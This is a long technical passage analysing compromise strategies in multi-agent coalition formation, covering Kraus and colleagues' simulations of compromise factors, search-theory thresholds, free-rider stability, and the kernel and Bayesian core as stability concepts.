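A lone compromiser roughly doubles the chance that a proposal made to it succeeds, because it accepts more offers. The chance that its own proposals succeed rises even more, from 13% to 65% in a coalition of four, because the extra money covers most of the other members' unexpected costs. Profits rise by a much smaller percentage, since agents that fail in one round can try again in the next, perhaps with other partners.

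Asking for even less soon stops being worthwhile. If a proposer in a three-member coalition lowers α from 0.8 to 0.7, it gives up another tenth of its share but can raise its chance of success only from 94% to about 99%.

At α = 1.02, the agent's profit fell sharply, which makes sense if agents know each other's costs. When the equal share is 20, such an agent demands 20.40 and refuses every offer of 20. If it makes the proposal, it leaves the other two members only 19.80 each, and they refuse because they expect 20. The agent can therefore lose the whole 20 by asking for 0.40 more. Errors in the cost estimates soften this effect a little. In the XYZ example with incomplete information, asking for 2% more lowers X's chance of finding an offer acceptable from 50% to 38%.

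### When everyone compromises

Kraus and colleagues next compared a population in which every agent used α = 0.8 with one in which every agent used α = 1. They measured social welfare, the sum of all agents' profits, as a fraction of their hill-climbing benchmark. They ran the comparison with both ranking rules and both kinds of information.

| Information | Ranking rule | Effect of α = 0.8 on total profit |
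|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Expert | Significant increase |
| Incomplete | Marginal | Significant increase, to about the level of the expert rule |
| Complete | Expert | Increase, but still below the marginal rule |
| Complete | Marginal | No increase |

The increase with incomplete information had a p-value below 0.001, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. With 1,500 runs in each population, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations would reach this level of significance. The researchers show the totals only in a bar graph and give no percentage for the increase.

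With incomplete information, the expert rule lost its advantage when agents compromised. Kraus and colleagues explain that compromising agents sign contracts faster, which leaves fewer conflicts for the expert rule to resolve. Under the marginal rule, agents that know only average costs often propose conflicting coalitions. If they all accept anything worth at least 80% of their first choice, it matters much less which coalition each ranks first, so they no longer need to settle on the same one, though the expert rule can still help them do so.

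The marginal rule with complete information had little room for improvement because all the agents already knew the value of every coalition. Compromise could still save them some rounds, but it could also lead them to accept less valuable coalitions. These two effects may have cancelled out.

Yet a lone compromiser gained under the same rule and with the same information. Since the total did not grow when every agent compromised, at least part of the lone agent's gain probably came at the expense of the others. It accepted a place in a coalition sooner than they did, and they had to wait or go without. With incomplete information, compromise also increased the total, so the agents were not just taking profits from each other.

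Kraus and colleagues chose α = 0.8 for the whole population because it was the best value for a lone agent, but it may not be the value that maximises total profit. They argue that with α = 0 the agents would sign every contract immediately and earn a high average profit, but would be easy to exploit. They compared total profits only at 0.8 and 1, so their results do not show how the total changes between 0 and 0.8.

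### Faster contracts, but no count of messages

Kraus and colleagues state in the 2004 paper that compromising agents sign contracts faster, but they give no number of rounds to support this and no counts of the messages sent or coalitions evaluated. They designed their strategies for agents with limited computing resources, but they measured profit in these experiments.

Higher profits don't measure how much faster the agents were. Some of the increase may come from signing the same contracts earlier, at a higher price, and some from coalitions like that of X, Y and Z, which would never have formed at α = 1. Such a coalition adds its whole profit to the total, while saving one round adds only about 3% on a typical task. A few extra coalitions could therefore raise profits as much as many saved rounds.

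The effect on communication could differ just as much. If compromise let 16 agents finish in five rounds instead of ten, the maximum number of proposals and replies would fall from 960 to 480. If it mainly helped agents near the end of the auction form coalitions that would otherwise have failed, the number of messages might hardly change.

### How far the value of 0.8 applies

The value of 0.8 comes from simulation, and the graph marks only eleven values of α. The marked values on either side of 0.8 are 0.7 and 0.85, so the best value could lie anywhere between them. Likewise, the best value with complete information, marked at 0.9, could lie anywhere between 0.85 and 1.

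All the simulations also used the same margins and the same spread of costs. The formula for accepting an offer shows why this matters. To accept an equal-split offer when its cost is *d* above average, an agent needs a compromise factor no higher than

α = (N′ − |C| · *d*)/(N′ − *d*).

In the XYZ example, an agent whose cost is two standard deviations above average, a difference of 4, needs an α of 0.86 or lower. An agent two standard deviations above average would need 0.69 or lower if either the spread of costs were twice as large or the profit on the task were half as large. A market with thin margins or poor cost estimates should therefore require a larger compromise than the simulated one did.

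The best α probably depends on the size of the coalition too. Under the assumptions behind the table of acceptance chances, a lone compromiser with only one chance to propose would earn most with an α of about 0.8 in a coalition of three, 0.7 in a coalition of four and 0.6 in a coalition of five. Agents that can try again in later rounds have less reason to give up so much, so the best values in the simulations would be higher. The simulated tasks had three, four or five subtasks, but Kraus and colleagues published combined results, not a separate best value for each size.

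Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2010) nevertheless kept the compromise factor of 0.8 in quite different conditions. In *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty*, they adapted the 2004 method as a benchmark for their own learning agents. Their five agents did not know how capable their partners were and formed coalitions 1,000 times in a row. Only one agent could propose in each round, and the adapted method used the kernel split instead of the equal one.

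Without learning, the adapted method earned almost nothing, while the best learning method earned close to half of what fully informed agents could have earned. The compromise did not necessarily cause this poor result. When Chalkiadakis and Boutilier added learning to the adapted method, it did about as well as a similar learning method with a different negotiation procedure. They also warned against comparing it directly with the original, because Kraus and colleagues had not designed the original for uncertainty about partners' capabilities. Because Chalkiadakis and Boutilier kept the factor of 0.8, their results don't show whether another value would have suited these agents better.

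Aknine and Shehory argue that a fixed factor is impractical because someone has to know the right value in advance or find it by experiment, and in many real applications neither is possible. To tune α for the flood-map market, a designer would have to simulate the market before the agents started negotiating. A realistic simulation would need data on the firms' costs, which the firms keep private.

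## Why lower demands shorten the search for partners

An agent can use search theory, a branch of economics, to calculate a compromise factor instead of finding one by trial and error. Search theory studies agents that must spend resources to see each new offer. If an agent knows how much it must spend to find one more offer, and how good offers tend to be, it can calculate the lowest offer worth accepting. The same calculation shows how much searching it avoids by demanding less.

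### Rounds and work per round

In the protocol of Kraus and colleagues, an agent's total computation is

initial ranking + (number of rounds × work per round),

and the system's total communication is the number of rounds times the messages per round. A lower demand reduces the number of rounds, because more proposals succeed. It reduces the work per round only if the agent also stops looking once it has found something acceptable.

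In the simulated setting with 16 agents and four tasks, an agent has 157 possible coalitions on average. Suppose an agent with 157 lowers its demand so that 31 of them are acceptable instead of 15. If it checks them in random order and stops at the first acceptable one, it evaluates about 5 on average instead of about 10. If it evaluates the whole list every round, it still evaluates 157. If it picks out all the acceptable coalitions and then plans each one in detail, it has more work than before, because it makes 31 plans instead of 15.

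The number of messages per round falls when agents join a coalition and leave the negotiation. With 16 agents and coalitions of four, each turn produces at most three proposal messages and three replies. If one coalition forms in each of four rounds, 16, 12, 8 and 4 agents take turns in successive rounds and send at most 240 messages in total. If all four coalitions form in the fourth round, all 16 agents take turns in every round, and the maximum is 384. Both negotiations last four rounds, so counting only rounds would not reveal the difference.

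### How long one agent should look

Suppose an agent sees offers one at a time. Each offer costs *c* to find and evaluate, and its value *y* comes from a known probability distribution *F*. The agent accepts the first offer worth more than some threshold *x*. Its expected payoff *V* from searching is then

V = −c + ∫ y dF(y) + F(x) · V,

where the integral runs over all *y* above *x*. The agent pays for one offer, receives its value if it is high enough, and otherwise (with probability *F*(*x*)) is back where it started.

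The agent should accept any offer worth more than it expects from searching on, so the best threshold, *x\**, equals *V*. Substituting *x\** for both *x* and *V* and rearranging gives

c = ∫ (y − x\*) dF(y), over all *y* above *x\**.

At this threshold, the cost of getting one more offer equals its expected improvement over *x\**, which economists call the reservation value. Sarne and Kraus, in *Cooperative Exploration in the Electronic Marketplace* (2005), use this standard result as a benchmark for buyer agents that search alone among online sellers.

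If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is (1 − *x\**)²/2. With a cost of 0.02 per offer, *x\** is 0.8. The table below compares this threshold with others.

| Accepts offers above | Offers expected | Average value accepted | Search cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
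| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

An agent that holds out for 0.98 spends more on searching than it gains. Near the best threshold, though, the payoff changes little while the number of offers changes a lot. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 saves a third of the search and costs the agent only about 2% of its payoff. (It is a coincidence that *x\** equals the value of α that did best in the simulations. At a cost of 0.005 per offer, *x\** would be 0.9.)

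That lower cost would also double the expected number of offers, from 5 to 10. Lowering the cost of communication can therefore increase traffic, because agents can be choosier.

The same method applies to B, which refused a profit of 16 in the flood-map example because it expected 20. Suppose B gets a new offer every round, equally likely to be worth anything from 10 to 20, and loses 0.5 for each round it waits. Its reservation value is 16.8, so it is right to refuse 16. If there is also a 10% chance each round that A and D go ahead with C and leave B with nothing, B's reservation value drops to about 13.6, and it should accept 16.

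This partly answers Aknine and Shehory's objection that nobody knows the right compromise in advance. The agent needs to know how good offers are in general, but not any particular partner's costs. Sarne and Kraus suggest that it could learn this from market indicators or from agents that observe the market. The method also assumes that the supply of offers never changes. In an auction with 16 agents and four tasks, fewer partners remain each time a coalition leaves, so the reservation value would have to change too.

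### When every partner must agree

Suppose a proposer needs three partners, each of which accepts with probability 0.5. All three accept with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so the proposer needs 8 proposals on average. If each partner accepts with probability 0.8, the chance that all three accept rises to 0.512, and the average falls to about 2 proposals.

| Partners needed | Proposals if each accepts with probability 0.5 | Proposals if each accepts with probability 0.8 |
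|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 4.8 |

The number of proposals saved grows quickly with the size of the coalition. Kraus and colleagues cap coalition size to shorten the list of candidates, and the cap also keeps down the number of proposals. Far fewer proposals are saved if only one agent lowers its demand. If three partners each have a 0.5 chance of accepting, raising one partner's chance to 0.8 reduces the expected number of proposals from 8 to 5.

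These figures are based on the assumptions that the partners decide independently and that every new proposal gives each of them a fresh chance to accept. The second assumption is false if the proposer repeats an offer to agents that will refuse it for the same reason each time, as in the example of X, Y and Z at α = 1.

Partners' decisions are correlated if the partners care about the same thing. *Sequential Decision Making in Parallel Two-Sided Economic Search* (Sarne and Arponen, 2007) studies pairs whose members get equal value from the partnership, such as two students who receive one grade for a joint assignment. If both have the same threshold, they accept or refuse together. With three such partners who share a threshold, raising the chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut the expected number of proposals only from 2 to 1.25.

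Dividing a fixed sum has the opposite effect, because more for one partner means less for another. If two partners must share 100 and each insists on more than 50, no split will satisfy both, even though a random split would satisfy each of them half the time.

### When everyone is choosy

In *The Search for Coalition Formation in Costly Environments* (2003), Sarne and Kraus modelled buyers who want a volume discount. Agents represent coalitions of various sizes and spend resources searching for others to join. When an agent meets a potential partner, it decides whether to accept or keep looking. Its best threshold for accepting depends on the thresholds other agents use, so Sarne and Kraus looked for an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. They developed efficient algorithms for a version limited to coalitions of two.

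Nahum, Sarne and colleagues (2014), in *Two-Sided Search With Experts*, restate the equilibrium condition for pairs from earlier economic work:

c = (1 − F(x\_others)) · ∫ (y − x\*) dF(y), over all *y* above *x\**.

The new factor is the probability that the other agent accepts. Each agent's value for the match is independent of its partner's. For a group of *k* agents, all of which must accept, this factor is raised to the power *k* − 1.

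The table below applies the condition to the earlier example, with evenly spread values and a cost of 0.02 per agent per meeting. It also gives the common threshold that would be best if all agents could commit to it.

| Group size | Equilibrium threshold | Meetings | Net payoff | Best common threshold | Meetings | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (searching alone) | 0.80 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
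| 2 | 0.66 | 8.5 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 5.4 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 11.2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 4.9 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 13.1 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 4.3 | 0.57 |

Agents that form larger groups demand less but still search longer. In groups of four, lowering everyone's threshold from 0.47 to 0.31 would cut the number of meetings by two thirds and raise each agent's payoff by about a fifth.

No agent has a reason to lower its demands alone. An agent that rejects a coalition makes the others in its group search again, but their extra searching does not reduce its own payoff. If the other agents all accepted anything above 0.31, an agent would do best to demand 0.65, which would earn it 0.65 instead of 0.57.

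This is consistent with the simulations by Kraus and colleagues, in which a lone agent gained by compromising. Their agents did not start from an equilibrium, because at α = 1 they demanded more than was in their own interest. The agents in the search model have already made every concession that benefits them individually, so any further compromise would mostly help the other agents.

Nahum and colleagues found that better information can lead agents to search longer and earn less. In their example, an agent first sees an optimistic estimate of a match's value, and the true value is 60% of the estimate on average. When each meeting costs 0.01, agents earn more if they see the true value (0.46 compared with 0.41). When each meeting costs 0.1, they earn slightly less (0.17 compared with 0.18). Agents that know the true value become pickier, and the number of meetings rises from 2.08 to 2.59.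 At that cost, each agent would earn more, 0.2, if everyone accepted the first match without looking at its value.

According to the abstract of *Facilitating the Search for Partners on Matching Platforms*, a platform can also often reduce wasted search by restricting what agents may do. For example, when the two sides of the market differ in size, the platform should let only the smaller side make the first contact.

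These losses depend on partners valuing the same match differently. When agents meet one pair at a time and both partners get equal value from a match, as in the joint assignment, neither refuses a match that the other would accept. Their equilibrium threshold is then 0.8, the same as for an agent searching alone. Splitting the profit equally may therefore shorten the search as well as seem fair, as long as the partners agree on how much profit there is.

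### Contacting several agents at once

Agents can also reduce the number of rounds by contacting several potential partners in each one. This lowers the average resources used per interaction, but *Agents' strategies for the dual parallel search in partnership formation applications* points out that the analysis has to account for how agents change their strategies when they all do this.

In an earlier model of such parallel search, an agent commits to its favourite and rejects all the others at the same time. If the favourite has committed to somebody else, the agent ends the round without a partner. Sarne and Arponen instead let an agent keep its other acceptable partners waiting and turn to the next best after a refusal. They prove that when everyone else uses the earlier procedure, an agent can only benefit from switching to this one. Accepting a second choice is also a compromise, and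 here it saves the agent another round of search.

In one of their examples, values are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, and contacting *N* agents in a round costs 0.2 + 0.02*N*. In equilibrium, every agent contacts nine others per round and accepts any partner with a value above 0.437. Their formulas imply that an agent finds a partner in about 87% of rounds, compared with only about 53% under the earlier procedure with the same number of contacts.

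Parallel search takes fewer rounds but more communication. Agents that met one at a time would need about 1.5 rounds, and so about 1.5 interactions each. With nine contacts per round, they need only about 1.15 rounds, roughly a quarter fewer, but about ten interactions, nearly seven times as many. Parallel search is still worthwhile in this example because most of the overhead of a round doesn't depend on the number of contacts.

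### Searching on behalf of a group

Agents that have formed a coalition can share the work of looking for deals. In the cooperative model of Sarne and Kraus, one agent searches on behalf of a group of buyers with different tastes, so an offer that one buyer would reject may suit another. If searching for a group costs no more per offer than searching for one buyer, joint search always increases the buyers' total payoff.

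Suppose two buyers have independent tastes, each wants an offer worth at least 0.8, and each offer costs 0.02 to examine. If they search separately, they examine an average of 10 offers in total, which costs 0.20. If they examine the same offers together, and the seller can supply both, they need an average of only 7.2 offers until both have found something, which costs 0.14. But coordination usually adds to the cost. If each offer costs the pair 0.03, the joint search costs 0.22, which is more than searching separately.

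In *Enhancing MAS Cooperative Search Through Coalition Partitioning* (2007), Manisterski, Sarne and Kraus avoid this problem by letting the group split up during the search. A buyer that finds a good enough offer can stop, and the others continue in a smaller, cheaper group. In the example, the pair would look at an average of 2.8 offers together before at least one buyer was satisfied. If the other was not, it would continue alone at 0.02 per offer. The total expected cost falls to 0.17, less than under either of the other arrangements. Here a lower demand reduces both the number of rounds and the cost of each, because satisfied agents leave the search earlier.

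The coalitions in both models maximise their members' total payoff and can use side payments to compensate members for settling early. Without these payments, a buyer might prefer to stay in the group and wait for something better while the others share the cost.

### Taking the first coalition that will do

Some designs accept less than the best coalition from the start. The cooperative agents of Soh and Tsatsoulis, which have to respond to events in time, form a coalition in two stages. When an agent detects an event, it lists the agents that would be useful by its own estimate. It then negotiates with these candidates, and each successful negotiation adds one member to the coalition.

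Adding members one by one avoids much of the difficulty of getting every member to accept the same proposal. Suppose a coalition needs three more members, each candidate accepts with probability 0.5, and any candidate that refuses can be replaced. The agent needs six negotiations on average. If it proposed complete coalitions instead, it would need an average of eight proposals, each sent to three agents, for a total of 24 messages before counting replies. Lower demands save less when members are added one by one, since raising the chance of acceptance to 0.8 would only reduce the average from six negotiations to 3.75. Self-interested agents may not want to join before they know who else will be in the coalition and what share is left for them, so this design suits cooperative agents better.

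Shehory's 2004 overview describes a low-complexity mechanism for thousands of agents, which appears to be the one that *Coalition formation for large-scale electronic markets* (Lerman and Shehory, 2000) proposed for buyers seeking volume discounts. Each buyer's agent goes to a randomly chosen vendor. If it meets another buyer there, the two form a coalition, and if it finds an existing coalition, it can join. The agents exchange no proposals or counterproposals. An agent learns how large a coalition is by asking the vendor for the current price, which falls by a fixed amount for each additional member.

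Lerman and Shehory wrote equations for how the number of coalitions of each size changes over time instead of simulating individual agents, so the amount of calculation in their analysis does not grow with the number of buyers. The main variable is how often agents leave a coalition compared with how often they join one. The table gives results for coalitions of at most six members, in which the largest possible saving per buyer is five price steps. The saving in the middle row comes from the paper's formula for the final distribution of coalitions.

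| Rate of leaving | Average saving, in price steps | Model time until the market settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (agents never leave) | 2.00 | Within about 60 |
| 0.01 | 3.96 | Within about 3,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.87 | About 1,000,000,000 |

Buying agents that stay in the first coalition they join settle quickly but get only 40% of the possible saving. Most end up in coalitions of two or three, which cannot merge and so stop growing once no single agents are left. If agents occasionally leave, small coalitions break up and larger ones can absorb their members. At the lowest rate of leaving, agents get 97% of the possible saving, but the wait is too long for any real market, where vendors fill their orders after a set time. A leaving rate of 0.01 achieves most of the improvement in a tiny fraction of that time.

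Settling for the first coalition in this model saves time but lowers the final payoff, unlike compromise in the simulations by Kraus and colleagues. The results differ because a refused proposal in their protocol often led to a lost round, while buyers in this model lose only time when they leave a small coalition.

Janovsky and DeLoach (2016), in *Multi-Agent Simulation Framework for Large-Scale Coalition Formation*, also simulate agents that repeatedly join and leave coalitions. This method finds suboptimal solutions for thousands of agents, while optimal solutions are, by their account, limited to a few dozen.

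### A cost limit and the number of rounds

Aknine and Shehory, who reported savings in messages and computation in 2005, later worked on agents whose tasks depend on each other. *Coalition Formation with Multiple Alternatives of Interdependent Tasks* (Sklab, Aknine and colleagues, 2022) introduces a one-shot coalition formation algorithm, OCFA. In one example, travellers want to share the cost of parts of their journeys. Each has several possible routes, and has little reason to commit to sharing the first leg of one before knowing whether anyone will share the next. The agents therefore negotiate all the coalitions for a route together.

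In each round, the agents send proposals, then acceptances, then confirmations. Only a mutual confirmation is binding. Each agent ranks its options by its expected gain and by what the others have been proposing, and it lowers the rank of options it has already proposed many times.

In the first experiment, three agents had the same six options, made up of 12 tasks, but different private costs. Each agent considered only options below a cost limit. Sklab and colleagues set this limit by taking the midpoint between the costs of the agent's cheapest and most expensive options and multiplying it by a factor of at most 1. A lower factor made the agents more demanding. The agents agreed in round 11 with a factor of 0.60 and in round 24 with a factor of 0.52.

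Lowering the limit by 13% more than doubled the number of rounds, but the amount of computation may not have changed in the same proportion. The agents update their rankings before each new set of proposals, so ending 13 rounds earlier saves a lot of work. However, a looser limit can also leave them with more options to rank in each round.

These results come from individual negotiations among three agents, so they show the direction of the effect better than its usual size. In a second experiment, Sklab and colleagues kept the same alternatives and the strict factor of 0.52 but changed the initial weights in the ranking formula. Among other changes, they reduced the weight of an agent's own gain from 30 to 8 and raised the weight of tasks that others were proposing from 5 to 20. The agents then agreed in round 10. If the private costs were the same in both experiments, changing the weights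 saved slightly more rounds than relaxing the cost limit to 0.60. Agents may therefore be able to shorten a negotiation without accepting higher costs, by proposing options that the others are more likely to want.

In that negotiation, one agent's favourite alternative was the worst one for the other two agents. It proposed this alternative in four of the first five rounds, tried two of its least preferred ones, and finally reached agreement on its second choice.

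Sklab and colleagues also compared OCFA with a simpler method in which each agent proposes only its favourite alternative. They tested groups of three to ten agents and measured how much each agent saved in task costs compared with the cheapest way of reaching its goal alone. With 19 alternatives per agent, average savings ranged from about 5% to 25% under the simpler method and started at about 25% under OCFA. This comparison does not count the rounds or messages the agents needed to achieve those savings.

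## Whether self-interested agents keep to the compromise

Agents agree sooner when all of them demand less, but each one earns most by free riding, that is, by holding out while the others compromise. Kraus and colleagues illustrate the problem with the extreme case of α = 0.

In the earlier example, X, Y and Z have a task with an estimated profit of 60. At α = 0, whoever proposes the coalition keeps nothing and gives the other two 30 each. If all three are equally likely to propose, each earns 20 on average. If Y alone switches to α = 1, it still receives 30 when X or Z proposes and keeps 20 when it proposes, so its average rises to 26.67. X and Z drop to 16.67 each. Either of them would then earn more by switching too, so the compromise does not last.

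### Testing for free riders

Kraus and colleagues looked for a value of α that was what they call an experimental equilibrium, meaning that in simulation a lone agent gains nothing by switching to any other strategy tested. In each test, all the agents but one used the same strategy. Where the table gives two p-values, the first is for incomplete information and the second for complete information.

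| All the others use | The lone agent uses | Result for the lone agent |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | α = 0.8 | Gains (p < 0.001) |
| α = 0.8 | Several other values of α | No gain |
| Equal split | Proportional split | Does worse (p = 0.004; 0.04) |
| Proportional split | Equal split | Gains (p < 0.001; 0.009) |
| Equal split, α = 0.8 | Kernel split, α = 0.8 | Does worse (p < 0.001) |
| Kernel split, α = 0.8 | Equal split, α = 0.8 | Gains (p < 0.001) |

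Agents in a population that splits profits equally would therefore keep doing so, while agents in the other two populations would have a reason to switch to the equal split. Compromise also made the marginal ranking rule stable when costs were private.

The result in the second row matters most for the stability of compromise, but it is reported in the least detail. Kraus and colleagues say that switching from 0.8 to another value was not profitable with either kind of information, but they do not list the values they tried or show the profits.

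### An equilibrium, not a dominant strategy

Kraus and colleagues conclude from these tests that α = 0.8 is a "dominant strategy". In game theory, a dominant strategy is at least as good as every alternative no matter what the other agents do. The tests cover too few cases to establish this, because all the other agents always used the same strategy.

An α of 0.8 can be the best reply to a population that also uses 0.8, but it isn't the best reply to every population. In the free-rider example, if X and Z use α = 0, Y earns an average of 25.33 with α = 0.8 but 26.67 with α = 1.

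*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives an example of the same distinction in simulated payoffs. Three bidders in a series of auctions each bid a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next item would add to the value of their winnings. A bidder that uses 0.3 holds out for the most profit. If all three use 0.3, each earns 51.5, and a lone bidder that switches to 0.5 earns only 44.2. That makes 0.3 an equilibrium. But if the other two use 0.7, a bidder earns 28.0 with 0.3 and 29.9 with 0.5, so 0.3 isn't dominant.

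The equilibrium also depends on the number of bidders. In the five-bidder version, everyone earns 37.6 if all use 0.3, but a lone bidder can now earn 39.2 by switching to 0.5. Kraus and colleagues simulated markets with between 6 and 16 agents and published combined results, so a value of α that is stable on average may not be stable in every market.

### Gains that the tests may have missed

A rough calculation suggests that a lone agent could gain a little by abandoning a compromise level of 0.8. When X, Y and Z all use 0.8, the proposer keeps 16 and gives the other two 22 each, for an average of 20. If Y moves to 0.9, it keeps 18 when it proposes and still accepts almost every offer of 22, which raises its average to 20.67, a gain of about 3%.

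Y can earn more by using different factors for accepting and making proposals. It can accept proposals as if α were 0.8 but keep a full share of 20 when it makes them. X and Z demand only about 16, so they nearly always agree, and Y earns an average of 21.33, 7% more than before. Kraus and colleagues describe strategies with a single α for both roles, so their tests probably didn't include this one.

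The calculation leaves out competition. Y's proposals are now less generous, and X and Z might have a better offer from somebody else. In the simulations, this may have cancelled the gain, or the gain may have been too small to detect. If an agent's profit varies between runs by about as much as its average, comparing two sets of 1,500 separate runs will usually miss a difference of less than 7%. Running both strategies on the same random configurations would make the comparison more sensitive.

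Kraus and colleagues recognise that an untested strategy might do better, and they use the kernel to address this. But the kernel concerns stability within an existing coalition, based on the claims its members have on each other. It can't show whether an agent should negotiate differently, which is what the deviation tests examine.

### How the kernel balances claims

In the flood-map example, the coalition of A, B and D has a net value of 60, and each member earns 20 under the equal split. C is left out and earns nothing. A, C and D could also make the map, with a net value of 54.

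The excess of an alternative coalition is its net value minus what its members earn now. For A, C and D, this is 54 − 40 = 14. A's maximum surplus over B, written *s*(A, B), is the largest excess of any coalition that includes A but not B, which here is also 14. B can't earn anything without A, so its best alternative is to be alone and lose its current 20, which gives *s*(B, A) = −20.

If *s*(A, B) is larger than *s*(B, A), A's demand on B is

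min[ (*s*(A, B) − *s*(B, A))/2, *u*(B) ],

where *u*(B) is B's current profit. Otherwise the demand is zero. Here it is half of 34, or 17. D can threaten to replace B in the same way and has the same demand.

An agent would not gain the whole surplus by leaving, because its new partners would want some of it. Blankenburg, Klusch and Shehory acknowledge this in *Fuzzy Kernel-Stable Coalitions Between Rational Agents* and treat the surplus as a measure of bargaining power rather than a realistic gain.

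A division is in the kernel when no member has a demand on another. Moving 17 from B to A leaves A with 37, B with 3 and D with 20. Neither A nor D then has a demand on B, but D has a demand of 8.50 on A. Moving 8.50 from A to D gives A and D 28.50 each, leaves B with 3, and puts the division in the kernel. B's cost is 6 lower than C's, and B receives half of the difference.

The kernel thus gives a larger share of the profit to agents that are harder to replace. In the simulations, weak agents often received offers of zero profit. Agents signed fewer contracts than with the equal split, and in most cases the average profit was substantially lower.

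*Coalition Formation among Rational Agents in Uncertain and Untrustworthy Environments* (Blankenburg, 2013) shows that agents can also manipulate the kernel by deception. If B claims a cost of 34 instead of its true cost of 30, the calculated net value falls to 56 and B's calculated profit falls to 1. But B's payment rises from 33 to 35, so its true profit rises from 3 to 5.

### Computing the kernel

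Kraus and colleagues approximate the kernel with a transfer method that R. E. Stearns published in 1968. An agent first picks its highest-ranked coalition and uses hill-climbing to guess which coalitions the remaining agents will form. It starts from an arbitrary division of each coalition's payoff. Then it calculates the demands between all members of its own coalition, makes the transfer for the largest demand, and recalculates with the new payoffs.

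In the printed instructions, the agent stops if the largest demand is above a threshold of 0.1 and continues otherwise. This must be the wrong way round, because in the flood-map example the agent would see a demand of 17 and stop before making a single transfer. It should stop when the largest demand is below 0.1. The error is probably only in the text, since a program that left the payoffs at their arbitrary starting values would be unlikely to produce the low demands that the study reports for the kernel.

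The method needs much more computation than an equal split, which takes one division once the agent has estimated the costs. With 16 agents, 16,384 coalitions include the first agent of any ordered pair and exclude the second, and a coalition of four contains 12 such pairs. Capping coalitions at four members reduces the 16,384 to 470. Blankenburg and colleagues also cap coalition size, which reduces the computation in their version from exponential to polynomial. Even with a cap, the agent has to recalculate the excesses after each transfer.

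To calculate an excess, an agent also has to estimate the profits of agents outside its coalition, including some that may not have joined any coalition yet.

### Compromise makes coalitions easier to break

Kraus and colleagues measured average demand in populations where all agents used the same rule. A lower average means the members' claims are closer to balance.

| Rule | Incomplete information | Complete information |
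|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Kernel with α = 0.8 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Equal split | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| Equal split with α = 0.8 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Proportional split | 5.33 | 5.47 |

Compromise increased average demand in all four comparisons. With the equal split, demand rose by 18% under incomplete information and 5% under complete information. With the kernel split, it rose by 21% and 60%, respectively.

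In the results of Kraus and colleagues, populations where everyone compromises are less stable than populations that use the same rule without compromise. Kraus and colleagues call the compromising populations the least stable, but this is correct only within each rule. By their own numbers, the proportional split without compromise is less stable than a compromising population that uses a different rule.

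The flood map suggests why compromise has this effect. With an equal split, A and D each have a demand of 17 on B, for a total of 34. If A proposes the coalition with α = 0.8, it keeps 16 and the others get 22 each. A and D then each have a demand of 19 on B, and A has a demand of 3 on D, so the total rises to 41. The total is also 41 if D proposes. If B proposes, the total falls to 26, because B was earning more than its bargaining position justified. The average total over the three possible proposers is 36. Compromise takes profit from whichever agent proposes, which usually increases the differences between the members.

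Average demand is still an imperfect measure of how easily a coalition would break up. In a game that Blankenburg uses, three agents can earn 12 together, any two can earn 10, and an agent alone earns nothing. A division of 4 each is in the kernel, so all the demands are zero. Yet any two agents could leave and earn 5 each. However the 12 is divided, some pair could gain by leaving, because each pair would need at least 10 to stay, which would take a total of 15.

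In the protocol of Kraus and colleagues, contracts are binding, so none of these demands leads to a breakup. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier say that a coalition in this protocol "walks away" from the negotiations. In a market where members could leave before the work began, A and D might accept B's proposal and then replace B with C. Compromise might still help coalitions form faster, but more of them might break up and have to renegotiate. Kraus and colleagues agree that the kernel might be important if coalitions could dissolve, but they didn't test such a protocol.

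### Whether time pressure sustains the compromise

Kraus and colleagues call the stability of compromise surprising, given the free-rider problem, and hypothesize that time pressure explains it. Prices fall and awards are first-come, so an agent that holds out may miss the good coalitions. All their simulations used the same discount rate and award rule, so they had no results without time pressure for comparison.

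The falling price seems too weak to explain the result by itself. A round of delay costs about 3% of the profit on a typical task. A lone agent with α = 0.8 in a coalition of four gives up an average of 5% of its share, so compromise would have to save it almost two rounds to make up for that loss. The award rule puts more pressure on agents to compromise, because an agent whose task goes to another coalition loses its whole share.

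The hypothesis also doesn't account for the coalitions that mistaken estimates block. Even if the price never fell and no other coalition wanted the task, X would still refuse Y's offer in every round because of its extra cost of 2. Agents that have private costs and don't learn from refusals should therefore benefit from some compromise even without time pressure.

Self-interested agents would probably not keep to 0.8, though. If an agent lost nothing by waiting, it could go back to demanding its full share, refuse the few offers that fell short, and wait for its turn to propose. The others would still accept its proposals. The stable value should therefore be higher than in the simulations but still below 1. With complete information it might reach 1, unless agents had to compete for a small number of suitable partners.

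Researchers could test this by running the simulations with constant prices and again with a steeper discount. They could also replace the first-come rule by having the manager collect applications until a deadline and then pick one at random. If compromise remained equally profitable for a lone agent under all these conditions, time pressure could not be the explanation.

### Stability when agents hold different beliefs

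*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2004) introduced the Bayesian core, a formal concept of stability for agents that don't know how capable their partners are. It builds on the core, the set of agreements that no group of agents could improve on by forming its own coalition. The Bayesian core uses each agent's own beliefs because agents may disagree under uncertainty about whether a group could do better.

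Chalkiadakis and Boutilier define two versions of the Bayesian core. An agreement is in the weak Bayesian core if no alternative coalition has members who all believe they would be strictly better off in it. It is in the strong Bayesian core if no agent believes that an alternative coalition would make it strictly better off and leave the other members at least as well off. In the strong version, one agent's mistaken belief can be enough to upset an agreement.

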